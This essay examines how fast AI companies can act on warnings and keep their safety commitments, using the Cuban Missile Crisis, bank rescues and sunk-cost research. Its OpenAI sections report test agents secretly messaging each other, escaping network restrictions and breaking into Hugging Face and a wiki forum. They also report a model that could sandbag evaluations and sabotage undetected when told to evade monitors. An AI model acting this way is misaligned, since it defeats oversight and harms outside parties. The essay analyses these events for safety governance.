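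Some of the mishaps came from the emergency measures. In Montana, crews hurrying to prepare new missiles skipped the normal safety checks and left the launch equipment and codes together in the silo, so one person could have launched a missile. On October 28, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. They had confused a test recording with a satellite, because the unit that normally warned them about passing satellites had been reassigned during the crisis.

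As far as anyone can tell, none of these events came close to starting a war on its own, but ten mishaps that each had a 1% chance of starting one would together have carried a risk of nearly 10%. Good discussion in Washington did little to reduce this kind of risk. Michael Dobbs, a journalist who interviewed veterans from both sides, concluded that the real danger came from events that neither leader could fully control.

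### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Kennedy had to reach an agreement with one man, Khrushchev, who could order the missiles home and did not want a war. An AI company that wants to pause may need several rivals to pause too. If there are five rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about 33%. This is one reason proposals to slow AI development often involve governments.

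The threat was also easier to see in 1962. Photographs showed the missiles, and only a small minority of Kennedy's advisers thought no action was needed. After the agreement, Americans could watch from planes and ships as the missiles left. A company has no comparably direct evidence of a model's hidden aims, so its staff could spend the whole six days arguing about whether there was a problem.

Giving the other side time may help less with AI than it did in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Khrushchev used the time to change his mind, and the head of a rival company might do the same, but waiting alone does not make a model safer.

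The blockade lasted until November 20, well past the "thirteen days" the crisis is known for. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons were still in Cuba on that date. They left on December 1. But the most dangerous part was over in two weeks, and some of the advisers were close to exhaustion by then. If a company's leaders spent six days on each of ten major decisions, one after another, they would use 41% of a 4.8-month window. If their method avoided disaster 95% of the time, they would have only a 60% chance of avoiding it in all ten decisions.

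Some of the methods take little time, though. The advisers wrote their competing plans and exchanged them within a day, less than 1% of that window. An AI company could ask one team to make the case for releasing a model and another to make the case for holding it back, then have each team criticize the other's case before the chief executive gives an opinion. This would be most useful for the few decisions that are hard to reverse.

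The company could also look for an option like the blockade, such as running a new model only on a few closely monitored tasks and loosening or tightening the limits as it learns more. It would need to check what new risks the restriction creates. For example, staff rushing to move a model onto secure computers might skip the usual checks, as the missile crews did in Montana.

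## Can boards, committees and regulators decide fast enough?

President Kennedy could gather his advisers within hours and order the navy to act. Most companies need several people or committees to agree before they act, and some of these meet on a fixed schedule. Suppose a board meets every six weeks while AI progresses ten times as fast as before. The time between two meetings would then bring as much progress as 420 days, or about 14 months, did at the old pace. To review the same amount of progress per meeting as before, the board would have to meet about every four days.

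Decision latency is the time from the first available warning to an action that takes effect. Waiting for a meeting is only part of it. Somebody has to notice the warning and escalate it to people who can act. Those people deliberate, somebody authorises an action, and others carry it out. The delays add up, so speeding up one stage helps little if most of the delay is in another.

| Delay | Example | Progress at the old pace if m = 10 | Share of a 4.8-month window |
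|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | OpenAI's limit for ruling out a false alarm | 5 hours | 0.01% |
| 72 hours | New York's deadline for reporting an incident | 1 month | 2% |
| 15 days | California's deadline | 5 months | 10% |
| 6 weeks | A gap between board meetings | 14 months | 29% |

Each layer of approval slows a decision. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a funder where grants pass through two to four layers. If each layer took two days, four would take eight days, or 80 days of progress at the old pace. Cotra has doubts about sudden changes in large organisations, so a company that will need quick answers in crunch time should probably remove some layers beforehand.

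Layers also filter warnings. If each layer passes on 90% of real warnings and half of false ones, four layers let through 66% of the real warnings and 6% of the false ones. Removing layers would let through more of both.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's response is unusually well documented, though mostly by OpenAI. On August 26, the company published a long technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates below come mainly from these two documents, and the last column gives the time since May 26.

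| Date | What happened | Days since first sighting |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | 0 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | 32 |
| July 5 | Responders find a serious compromise and take the affected service offline | 40 |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume | 42 |
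| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| July 19 | A new alert leads staff to start stopping the tests | 54 |
| July 20 | OpenAI blocks the test completely and connects it to the break-in | 55 |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 56 |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model most responsible | 60 |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and new rules for alerts | 84 |

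The agents left their first message for one another on May 12, and a team at the company noticed about two weeks later. Escalation went much worse. When responders dealt with the compromise on July 5, almost six weeks after the team noticed, the leaders in charge still didn't understand that agents had been communicating with one another.

OpenAI's staff misjudged a warning on June 27. According to the company's technical report, responders traced the alert to a particular cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

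Responders acted quickly on July 5 but dealt with only part of the problem. They took the service offline that day, repaired the weaknesses they had found and let testing resume two days later. They treated the incident as a security fault and did not yet understand what it implied about the agents' behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days after testing resumed.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI learned on July 20 that it had accidentally carried out the attack itself. It had contacted Hugging Face about stolen login credentials and heard that the company had already replaced some of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

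The shutdown began quickly, but finding everything that had to be shut down took longer. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on July 19, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. On July 23 they reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but they then found and shut down one more version on July 29.

More than 99% of the time between the first sighting and the first effective stop had passed before the July 19 alert. A faster shutdown procedure would have saved a few hours of those eight weeks, and more frequent board meetings might have saved nothing. The board wasn't part of the urgent decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI briefed that committee regularly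 once the response had begun, but before then the committee couldn't have asked about a warning that had stayed within the team that saw it.

OpenAI says its newer system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the June 27 alert had arrived two weeks before the break-in, so another warning would have helped only if people had responded to it differently.

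This is easier to say in hindsight, because the on-call staff had to judge one alert without knowing what would follow. The published timeline also doesn't show how many harmless alerts they were handling. OpenAI's technical report concludes that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

An earlier stop might not have prevented the break-in either, since the agents found new ways around the restrictions after the July 5 repairs. But acting in late May would have given OpenAI a better chance, because it could have fixed the problem before a new and highly persistent model learned anything from it. The company began training that model on June 11, while the unauthorised message board was still in use, according to Willison's timeline, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

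### New rules and a second test

OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The change in the burden of proof may matter more than the time limit. In June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, the same uncertainty would be a reason to pause. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden before the Challenger launch, when they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

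The new system failed at a different point on September 20. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes later, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes after that. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

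The episode took about two hours and 42 minutes, compared with eight weeks for the earlier one. More than 90% of this shorter time came after the alert, so carrying out the stop had become the slowest stage. An automatic stop can add to the delay if people assume it has worked and turn to something else, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

Larger decisions also got faster. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning began in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026), but the public heard about it only on August 18. OpenAI announced a broader pause five days after the September incident. The first pause was partly a response to Hugging Face and partly a response to OpenAI's worries about its Astra model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes it as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development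 over safety.

### When the legal clock starts

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give large developers 72 hours.

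The difference between 72 hours and 15 days sounds large, but a lot depends on when a company is considered to have discovered the incident. These would have been OpenAI's deadlines if each law had applied:

| Date of discovery | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

Only the 72-hour deadlines counted from the two earlier possible discovery dates fall before July 11, when the break-in began. A company that is slow to recognise an incident gets more time to report it. If discovery means July 20, when OpenAI understood what its agents had done, the deadlines under both laws would have fallen after OpenAI told the public.

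The attack never triggered California's reporting deadline. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the break-in caused no harm on that scale. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily and has since asked the state to toughen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

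Voluntary disclosure was much slower in other cases. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and that the authorities did not learn of this until September. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks about agents taking over the forum while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack.

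An official who receives a report on day 15 still has to understand it, decide what to do and find somebody with the legal power to do it. In July, two members of Congress proposed letting the secretary of homeland security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous AI systems. A separate bill in the Senate would leave the shutdown switch with the companies, but another senator blocked it in September. On September 18, California's governor ordered officials to begin working towards a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models. That was 59 days after OpenAI's public disclosure. If m were 10, that delay would equal more than 19 months of progress at the old pace.

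### A weekend in March 2023

Governments can act much faster when they have prepared. On Thursday, March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, a large lender to technology companies. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday. By Sunday evening, the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had announced that customers could withdraw all their money on Monday, including deposits above the usual insurance limit of $250,000.

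The FDIC had taken over hundreds of failed banks before. It had trained staff, an insurance fund and the legal power to run a closed bank. A 1991 law also specified who had to agree before the FDIC could protect the uninsured deposits: two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, and the treasury secretary after consulting the president. That was a lot of approval to get in one weekend, but officials already knew whose they needed.

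The Federal Reserve's own review found that, before the rescue, its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. Preparation had sped up authorising and carrying out the rescue, but the earlier warnings were acted on about as slowly as those at OpenAI.

Hugging Face, which needed nobody else's permission to protect its own computers, is a smaller example of quick action. Its security staff and AI agents had already detected and stopped the attack by the time OpenAI made contact on July 20, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement.

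An AI regulator would have a harder job than the FDIC. Stan reports that experts doubt shutdown switches would work, because large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep running when one part fails. A model's developer may not control all of those data centres, and no regulator has practised shutting a model down.

### The cost of acting faster

A company can shorten the later stages by letting junior staff stop a run themselves, or by having software stop it automatically, but both will sometimes stop harmless work. Suppose agents carry out 10,000 runs a day, and one of them is dangerous. A monitor that catches 95% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones will produce about ten false alarms a day, and only about 9% of its alerts will be real.

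Stopping a run after every alert can still be the right policy. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the loss from letting a dangerous run continue and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping is better on average if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

With p at about 9%, L must exceed about ten and a half times C to justify a stop. Ending a single test run wastes a few hours of computing, and staff can usually restart it, so an automatic stop easily meets that threshold. Halting all of a company's training for two weeks could use up half of a one-month lead over its rivals. An alert that is 91% likely to be false would seldom justify such a halt on its own, so leaders need to be able to investigate first.

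The invented numbers leave out the burden on staff and the computing power that monitoring needs. If staff use the full 30 minutes on each of the ten daily false alarms, they spend five hours a day on them, and about three of the alarms would come during an eight-hour night. People who keep waking up for nothing may start dismissing alerts without looking properly. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

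Shutting down an AI system can itself be dangerous. If a company relies on AI to defend its networks, an attacker who knows what triggers an automatic shutdown could use it to disable those defenses. Such systems might need a slower fallback, such as restricting what the AI can do while keeping it running.

Giving junior staff more authority doesn't give them more information. The on-call staff on June 27 had enough influence to keep the test running, and they quickly made the wrong choice. A rule that lets anyone stop a run but requires senior people to approve its restart would make that kind of mistake less likely. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about both decisions. Delay does the least harm at the restart. Two more days of checking before July 7 would have meant losing two days of testing, and somebody might have used that time to ask the team that saw the message board in May.

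## Would a failing plan be abandoned in time?

Giving up an alignment plan that hundreds of people have worked on for months is a much bigger loss than stopping one test run, and there may be no single alert that shows the plan has failed. Leaders might have to decide based only on a string of disappointing results, while the people who chose the plan argue that it needs a little longer.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back. It shouldn't affect what people do next, because it is gone whatever they decide. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. It differs from the gradual acceptance of warning signs at NASA, because people who escalate may know that things are going badly.

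### When carrying on makes sense

Suppose a company budgets $100 million to build an AI system that checks other AI systems' research. A working version would be worth $150 million to the company, and the project starts with an 80% chance of success. The expected payoff is $120 million, which is more than the budget, so the project is worth starting.

After the company has spent $80 million, a test goes badly. Finishing would cost another $20 million, and the right choice depends on how far the chance of success has fallen:

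| Chance of success now | Expected loss if the company stops | Expected loss if it finishes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 million | $85 million | Stop |
| 30% | $80 million | $55 million | Finish |

At 10%, the company would be paying $20 million for an expected $15 million, so it should stop even though it has spent most of the budget. At 30%, it would be paying $20 million for an expected $45 million, so finishing is better than stopping, although the project as a whole now looks like a mistake.

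The break-even chance is 20/150, or about 13%. Before the company had spent anything, it was 100/150, or about 67%. It can therefore be right to finish a project at odds that would not have justified starting it, because there is less left to spend. An outsider can't tell whether a company's leaders are being irrational just from seeing them persist with a troubled plan.

### The classic experiments

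The best-known experiment on escalation is *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), by Barry Staw, who later helped develop the theory of threat rigidity. Business students played an executive who had to give $10 million of research money to one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between them. Some were told that their chosen division had recovered, and others that it had kept losing money. Another group made only the second decision, after a predecessor had made the first.

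Students gave the most to the earlier choice when it was failing and they had made it themselves. Staw attributed this to people investing more to justify their original decision.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had nearly finished developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a faster, more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the research budget to finish the plane. When the company had not started the project, only 10 of 60 would have funded it.

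In a repeat of the experiment, students who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, and the others put it at 34%. If leaders in the earlier example overestimated a true chance of 10% by the same seven points, they would think it was 17%, which is above the break-even point, and would finish a project they should stop.

Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real money, in which a theatre gave a discount to randomly chosen season-ticket buyers. People who paid full price used about 4.1 tickets over the first five plays, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference would not have been significant in a standard two-sided test, and there was no significant difference over the last five plays. Students who had recently learned about sunk costs in class did no better on one of the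 questions than students who had never taken an economics course.

### How well have these findings held up?

*Cleaning up the big muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, combined much of the research. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) cites it as evidence that anticipated regret strongly affects whether people persist. But a meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if researchers mainly publish positive results, so direct replications are a useful check.

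Staw's result has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers gave his scenario to 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than Staw had, and reported in *Economics and Business Review* (2021) that they found no escalation. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. The researchers had not asked participants to justify their first choice in writing, as Staw had, and doing so might have made his students feel more committed to it. But Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, had also found no escalation when people were responsible for a failing choice.

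Other results are more favourable. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation in 257 undergraduates, though neither was necessary. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw.

Arkes and Blumer's own evidence on responsibility was mixed too. When they described the airline company in the third person, the share of students who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%, but a similar change to a question about ski trips had no clear effect. They thought people mainly want to avoid looking wasteful. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies of that idea and confirmed two.

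People often keep putting money into a failing project, at least in questionnaires, but it is much less certain that they do so because they made the original choice.

### Would AI companies escalate?

Nobody has tested AI developers for escalation of commitment, so applying this research to them means extrapolating, mostly from students who had nothing at stake. Still, a plan to hand most alignment work to AI would have several features that could make it hard to abandon.

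The leaders who would have to abandon the plan are often the people who chose it. Several companies have published some form of it, so a leader who dropped it would have to explain why in public, and might also have to admit that the company had no good way to make its next model safe. But the failed replications are a reason not to assume that new leaders would decide very differently.

Evidence of failure would probably be ambiguous. An AI reviewer might catch more planted errors in code than it did the month before but fewer in conceptual arguments, and people could reasonably disagree about which change mattered more. Nickel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which past success made people slower to leave failing ventures, particularly when feedback was unclear. The same could happen at AI companies, which have had a great deal of past success.

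A better model will also usually be on the way, and leaders could go on waiting for the next one indefinitely if they don't lower their estimate of its chances after each failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method for aligning AI can work at all and, if it can, each new model has a 50% chance of making it work. The first model then has a 25% chance of success. Each failure is evidence against the method itself, so after three failures the next model's chance is less than 6%.

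Waiting is sometimes reasonable, however. If each model is far more capable than the last, a weak model's failure is little evidence that a stronger one will fail, and the case for automated alignment research depends on AI getting better at the work. But each new model also brings the company closer to systems that people can't control.

Finally, the company may have nothing else ready. Suppose its backup plan is to use only weaker models under tight restrictions, and that this takes about three months to set up. These invented figures give the chance of keeping AI under control at two points in a 4.8-month window:

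| Time of decision | If the company carries on | If it switches to the backup |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 40% | 50% |
| After 4 months | 15% | 5% |

After four months, carrying on is a bad choice but still better than switching. The mistake was failing to switch three months earlier. A company that had a small team preparing the backup from the start could switch much later, but that team would have had to give up other work.

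Leaders might ask AI for a second opinion on whether to stop. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini model on versions of Staw's task. Acting alone, the model put an average of only $4.65 million of the $20 million into a failing division it had chosen. When two copies decided together as equals, they escalated 99.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised.

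In another version, Barkett and colleagues told the model that it was an executive who had championed the failing division for over 20 years, had stock options tied to it and was going through a divorce. The model gave that division about 69% of the money. The stock options gave the executive a selfish reason to favor the division, so this version is a poor test of sunk costs. The model is well over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. But a company that plans to rely on a group of AI advisers should test them as a group, since good judgment from one copy may not carry over to the group.

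### What makes it easier to stop?

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to make people respond to evidence that a project was failing. The three that worked best were setting minimum targets in advance and changing course if the project missed them, making failure less threatening, and judging people on their decision process rather than the outcome.

As a minimum target for automated alignment, a company might require that, by the end of the second month, AI reviewers catch at least 60% of the errors people have planted in a body of research. If they don't, the company switches to its backup. It would have to set the target before seeing the results, because people who have already seen a score of 55% can easily persuade themselves that 50% would have been enough.

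Leaders who don't want an automatic rule could schedule a serious discussion instead. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, 2017) describes three experiments, two based on poker, in which planning beforehand to think carefully at a critical point made people less likely to stick to a failing course. Such a discussion takes little time, but a company could hold one and still decide to carry on for bad reasons.

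Making failure less threatening could mean promising the head of a project that they won't lose their job for stopping it. Judging the process would protect a leader who followed an agreed procedure and stopped a plan, even if it later turned out that the plan would have worked. Evidence from real workplaces is less clear. Dunegan tested two common recommendations in a working organisation. He found no support for reducing the risk of project failure as a way to limit escalation, and conditional support for having different people make the first and later decisions.

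*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation of commitment in commercial lending. As a side effect, some lenders avoided downgrading risky borrowers when a downgrade would have led the bank to intervene, and committed more to those borrowers.

An AI company could easily create the same problem. If a failed honesty test meant another team would take over the project, the original team would have a reason to call the result inconclusive or rerun the test until the model passed. So somebody outside the project should run the test and record the result.

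It is also unclear how much a new decision-maker helps. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, classes the result of a 2022 study of this question as mixed. A replacement who needed two weeks to understand the project would use about 10% of a 4.8-month window. It would be quicker to choose a reviewer at the start who had no part in choosing the plan, and keep that person informed.

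### The risk of quitting too early

Leaders under public pressure might also abandon a plan too early. If newspapers reported one embarrassing error by an AI reviewer, a company might drop a plan that was working better than any alternative. Past investment doesn't always make people persist. Białek and colleagues cite research in which the same participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in hypothetical questions and the reverse effect when researchers observed their actual behaviour.

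OpenAI's Superalignment programme is the best-known alignment plan that a company has abandoned. OpenAI dissolved the team early, which doesn't look like escalation of commitment, though the company didn't give up on automating research.

Minimum targets can also lead a company to abandon a good plan. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of working, and that it has an 80% chance of meeting its target if it works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A company that always stops after a missed target would abandon one in five of the plans that would have worked. After a miss, the plan still has about a 22% chance of working, so the company has good reason to switch to a backup with a 50% chance of success, but not to one with a 10% chance.

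Quitting one project too early can also affect the decision about whether to quit the next. In two experiments with 302 innovation managers, Nickel and colleagues found that having wrongly abandoned a promising project made managers expect more regret if they dropped another. Among those most focused on potential gains, this expected regret increased commitment to a failing project. A company that gave up on a method and then saw a rival succeed with it might hold on too long the next time.

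The downside of abandoning an alignment plan also depends on what else the company stops. If it keeps training stronger models, it faces the same danger without the safety work. A rule for abandoning the plan should therefore also cover what happens to the models that the plan was supposed to make safe.

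## Do commitments made in calm times hold under pressure?

A rule for abandoning a failing plan helps only if the company follows it when the time comes. Such a rule is a precommitment, a decision that restricts one's own later choices. AI developers have put many of their precommitments into safety frameworks, published policies on which AI capabilities should trigger which safeguards or pauses.

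### Why a good plan can stop being attractive

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how a sensible plan can fail even if nobody learns anything new. Suppose a government announces that it will never build dams on a flood plain, to discourage people from building houses there. If people build there anyway, protecting their houses becomes worthwhile, and the government builds the dams. People who expect this have no reason to stay away. The plan is time-inconsistent, because the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out after others have acted.

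A pledge to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose two AI developers are about a month apart, and the leader considers promising to pause if its model crosses a danger threshold. The rival would hold back too, but only if it believed the promise. These invented payoffs show how good each outcome is for the leader, after allowing for the danger:

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
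| Leader pauses | 80 | 20 |
| Leader continues | 90 | 40 |

In advance, the leader would rather have both companies stop (80 points) than both continue (40), so its best plan is to promise to pause. But when its model crosses the threshold with the rival close behind, the leader gets 10 more points by continuing if the rival has held back and 20 more if it hasn't, so it continues. A rival that foresees this won't hold back, and the leader ends up with 40 points.

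A penalty for breaking the promise could solve the problem. With a 15-point penalty, the leader would pause if the rival held back (80 points, against 75 for continuing) but continue if the rival continued (25 points, against 20 for pausing). A 25-point penalty would make the promise firmer, because the leader would pause in both cases, but the leader would get only 20 points if the rival continued.

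Pressure can also distort how people see the payoffs. The economist George Loewenstein argued in *Out of Control* (1996) that people in a calm state underestimate how much pain, fear or craving will change what they want. He cited a study in which most pregnant women wanted to avoid anaesthesia when asked a month before giving birth, but preferences shifted towards it during active labour. In a later experiment by Dan Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), male students reported being more willing to take sexual risks when aroused than when not. Only 35 students took part, and neither study is strong evidence about how executives react when a rival is catching up. But if the leader in the example overrated continuing by ten points under pressure, the 15-point penalty would no longer be enough.

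Changing one's mind isn't always a mistake, though. A woman in labour knows more about the pain than she did a month earlier, and a company may know more about its model than when it wrote its policy.

Thomas Schelling, another economist, studied how people make their own promises hard to break. In a 1984 lecture, he described a Denver cocaine addiction clinic. A doctor in treatment there could write a letter to the state medical board confessing to drug use and leave it with the clinic. If a random test found cocaine, the clinic would send the letter. This works because the doctor no longer controls the letter. Schelling also argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that binding oneself can change what an opponent does, which is what the leader in the example needs.

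### What became of earlier pledges

In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power at the time. The pledge had no such device, and outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept it. Fortune's sources said it never did. If OpenAI's total computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, the promised amount would be only 8% of the total after one year and about 3% after two, so the pledge should have become easier to keep. But when Jan Leike left, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

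OpenAI gave itself more room to change its safety requirements in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which lets it relax them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to them. It would also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that a rival's release could raise the danger to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it.

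The clause works somewhat like the 15-point penalty, since it holds OpenAI to its promise only while its rivals are careful too. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. If every developer had a similar clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all.

Anthropic loosened its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in stages:

| Date | Anthropic's position on pausing |
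|---|---|
| September 2023 | It would pause if its safety measures fell behind, and might loosen this in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly |
| October 2024 | It would still pause if it lacked the required safeguards, but might lower them if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | It rolled back the commitment to pause |

Anthropic presented the 2024 revision as a more flexible approach based on a year's experience. It justified the new exception by arguing that its contribution to the danger would be small if someone else was already being reckless. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for the model, which no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders.

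Anthropic argued for its 2026 change on the grounds that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without strong ones (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This case is the right-hand column of the payoff table, where pausing alone is worth 20 and continuing is worth 40.

Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so their existence can't explain the change. By 2026 it might have learned that its rivals would not follow its example, or it might have found the promise less appealing as the time to keep it approached. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Axios reports that in June Anthropic called for a global pause, which fits the first explanation, but only weakly, because calling for a pause is much easier than pausing.

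### The Astra decision

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its own framework, which defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

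Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not specified them when it published the rule. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

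On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then paused any work with Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements, and monitored all use of Astra as an agent.

Eleven days later, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It was also somewhat unclear who was responsible for the framework. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

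OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. In expert tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it announced the first finding.

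OpenAI had some good evidence for that judgment. In tests designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests to tempt models into attacking surrounding systems instead of doing their task, as its agents had done to Hugging Face. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests, and Astra attempted none.

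But Astra was also harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI stressed that it had asked the model to misbehave in most of these tests. The framework sets no figure for how much evasion is too much. The 2025 critique had criticized the framework for not saying how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

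OpenAI kept some parts of its commitment better than others:

| Part of the framework | What OpenAI did | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected update before any model became Critical | Announced a rewrite after the first finding, and released Astra under the 2025 version | No |
| Halt development until it had specified a Critical standard | Paused some Astra work and continued the rest | Partly at best |
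| Protect a Critical model during development | Added isolation and monitoring once it suspected the danger | Largely, from August 7 |
| Release only with sufficient safeguards | Delayed parts of the release until it judged them sufficient | Yes, by its own judgment |

The halt is the most debatable point. According to Fortune, the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development of such a model. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alan Chan of GovAI thought the slowdown broadly fitted the framework. OpenAI could argue that the security requirements it announced on August 7 were the missing standard, so work that met them never had to stop. But most people who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected more.

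The two-week training pause began in late July, before the finding, so it doesn't settle the question. The framework may still have helped by giving staff an agreed point at which to slow down. The Hugging Face break-in had already made the company more cautious, so nobody can say how it would have treated Astra otherwise.

### Fixed rules or judgment at the time?

Early rules can be wrong because developers may misjudge a model, and a rule that applies only to models considered dangerous won't cover one whose abilities they have underestimated. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

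The framework's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself may also come too late. A model can reach it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. At five times the old pace, a four-year gap would shrink to less than ten months. If people needed three months to confirm the speedup, nearly a third of that time would be gone before they had to halt. The framework has an earlier trigger, an AI research scientist better than any human, but people might disagree about when a model had become one.

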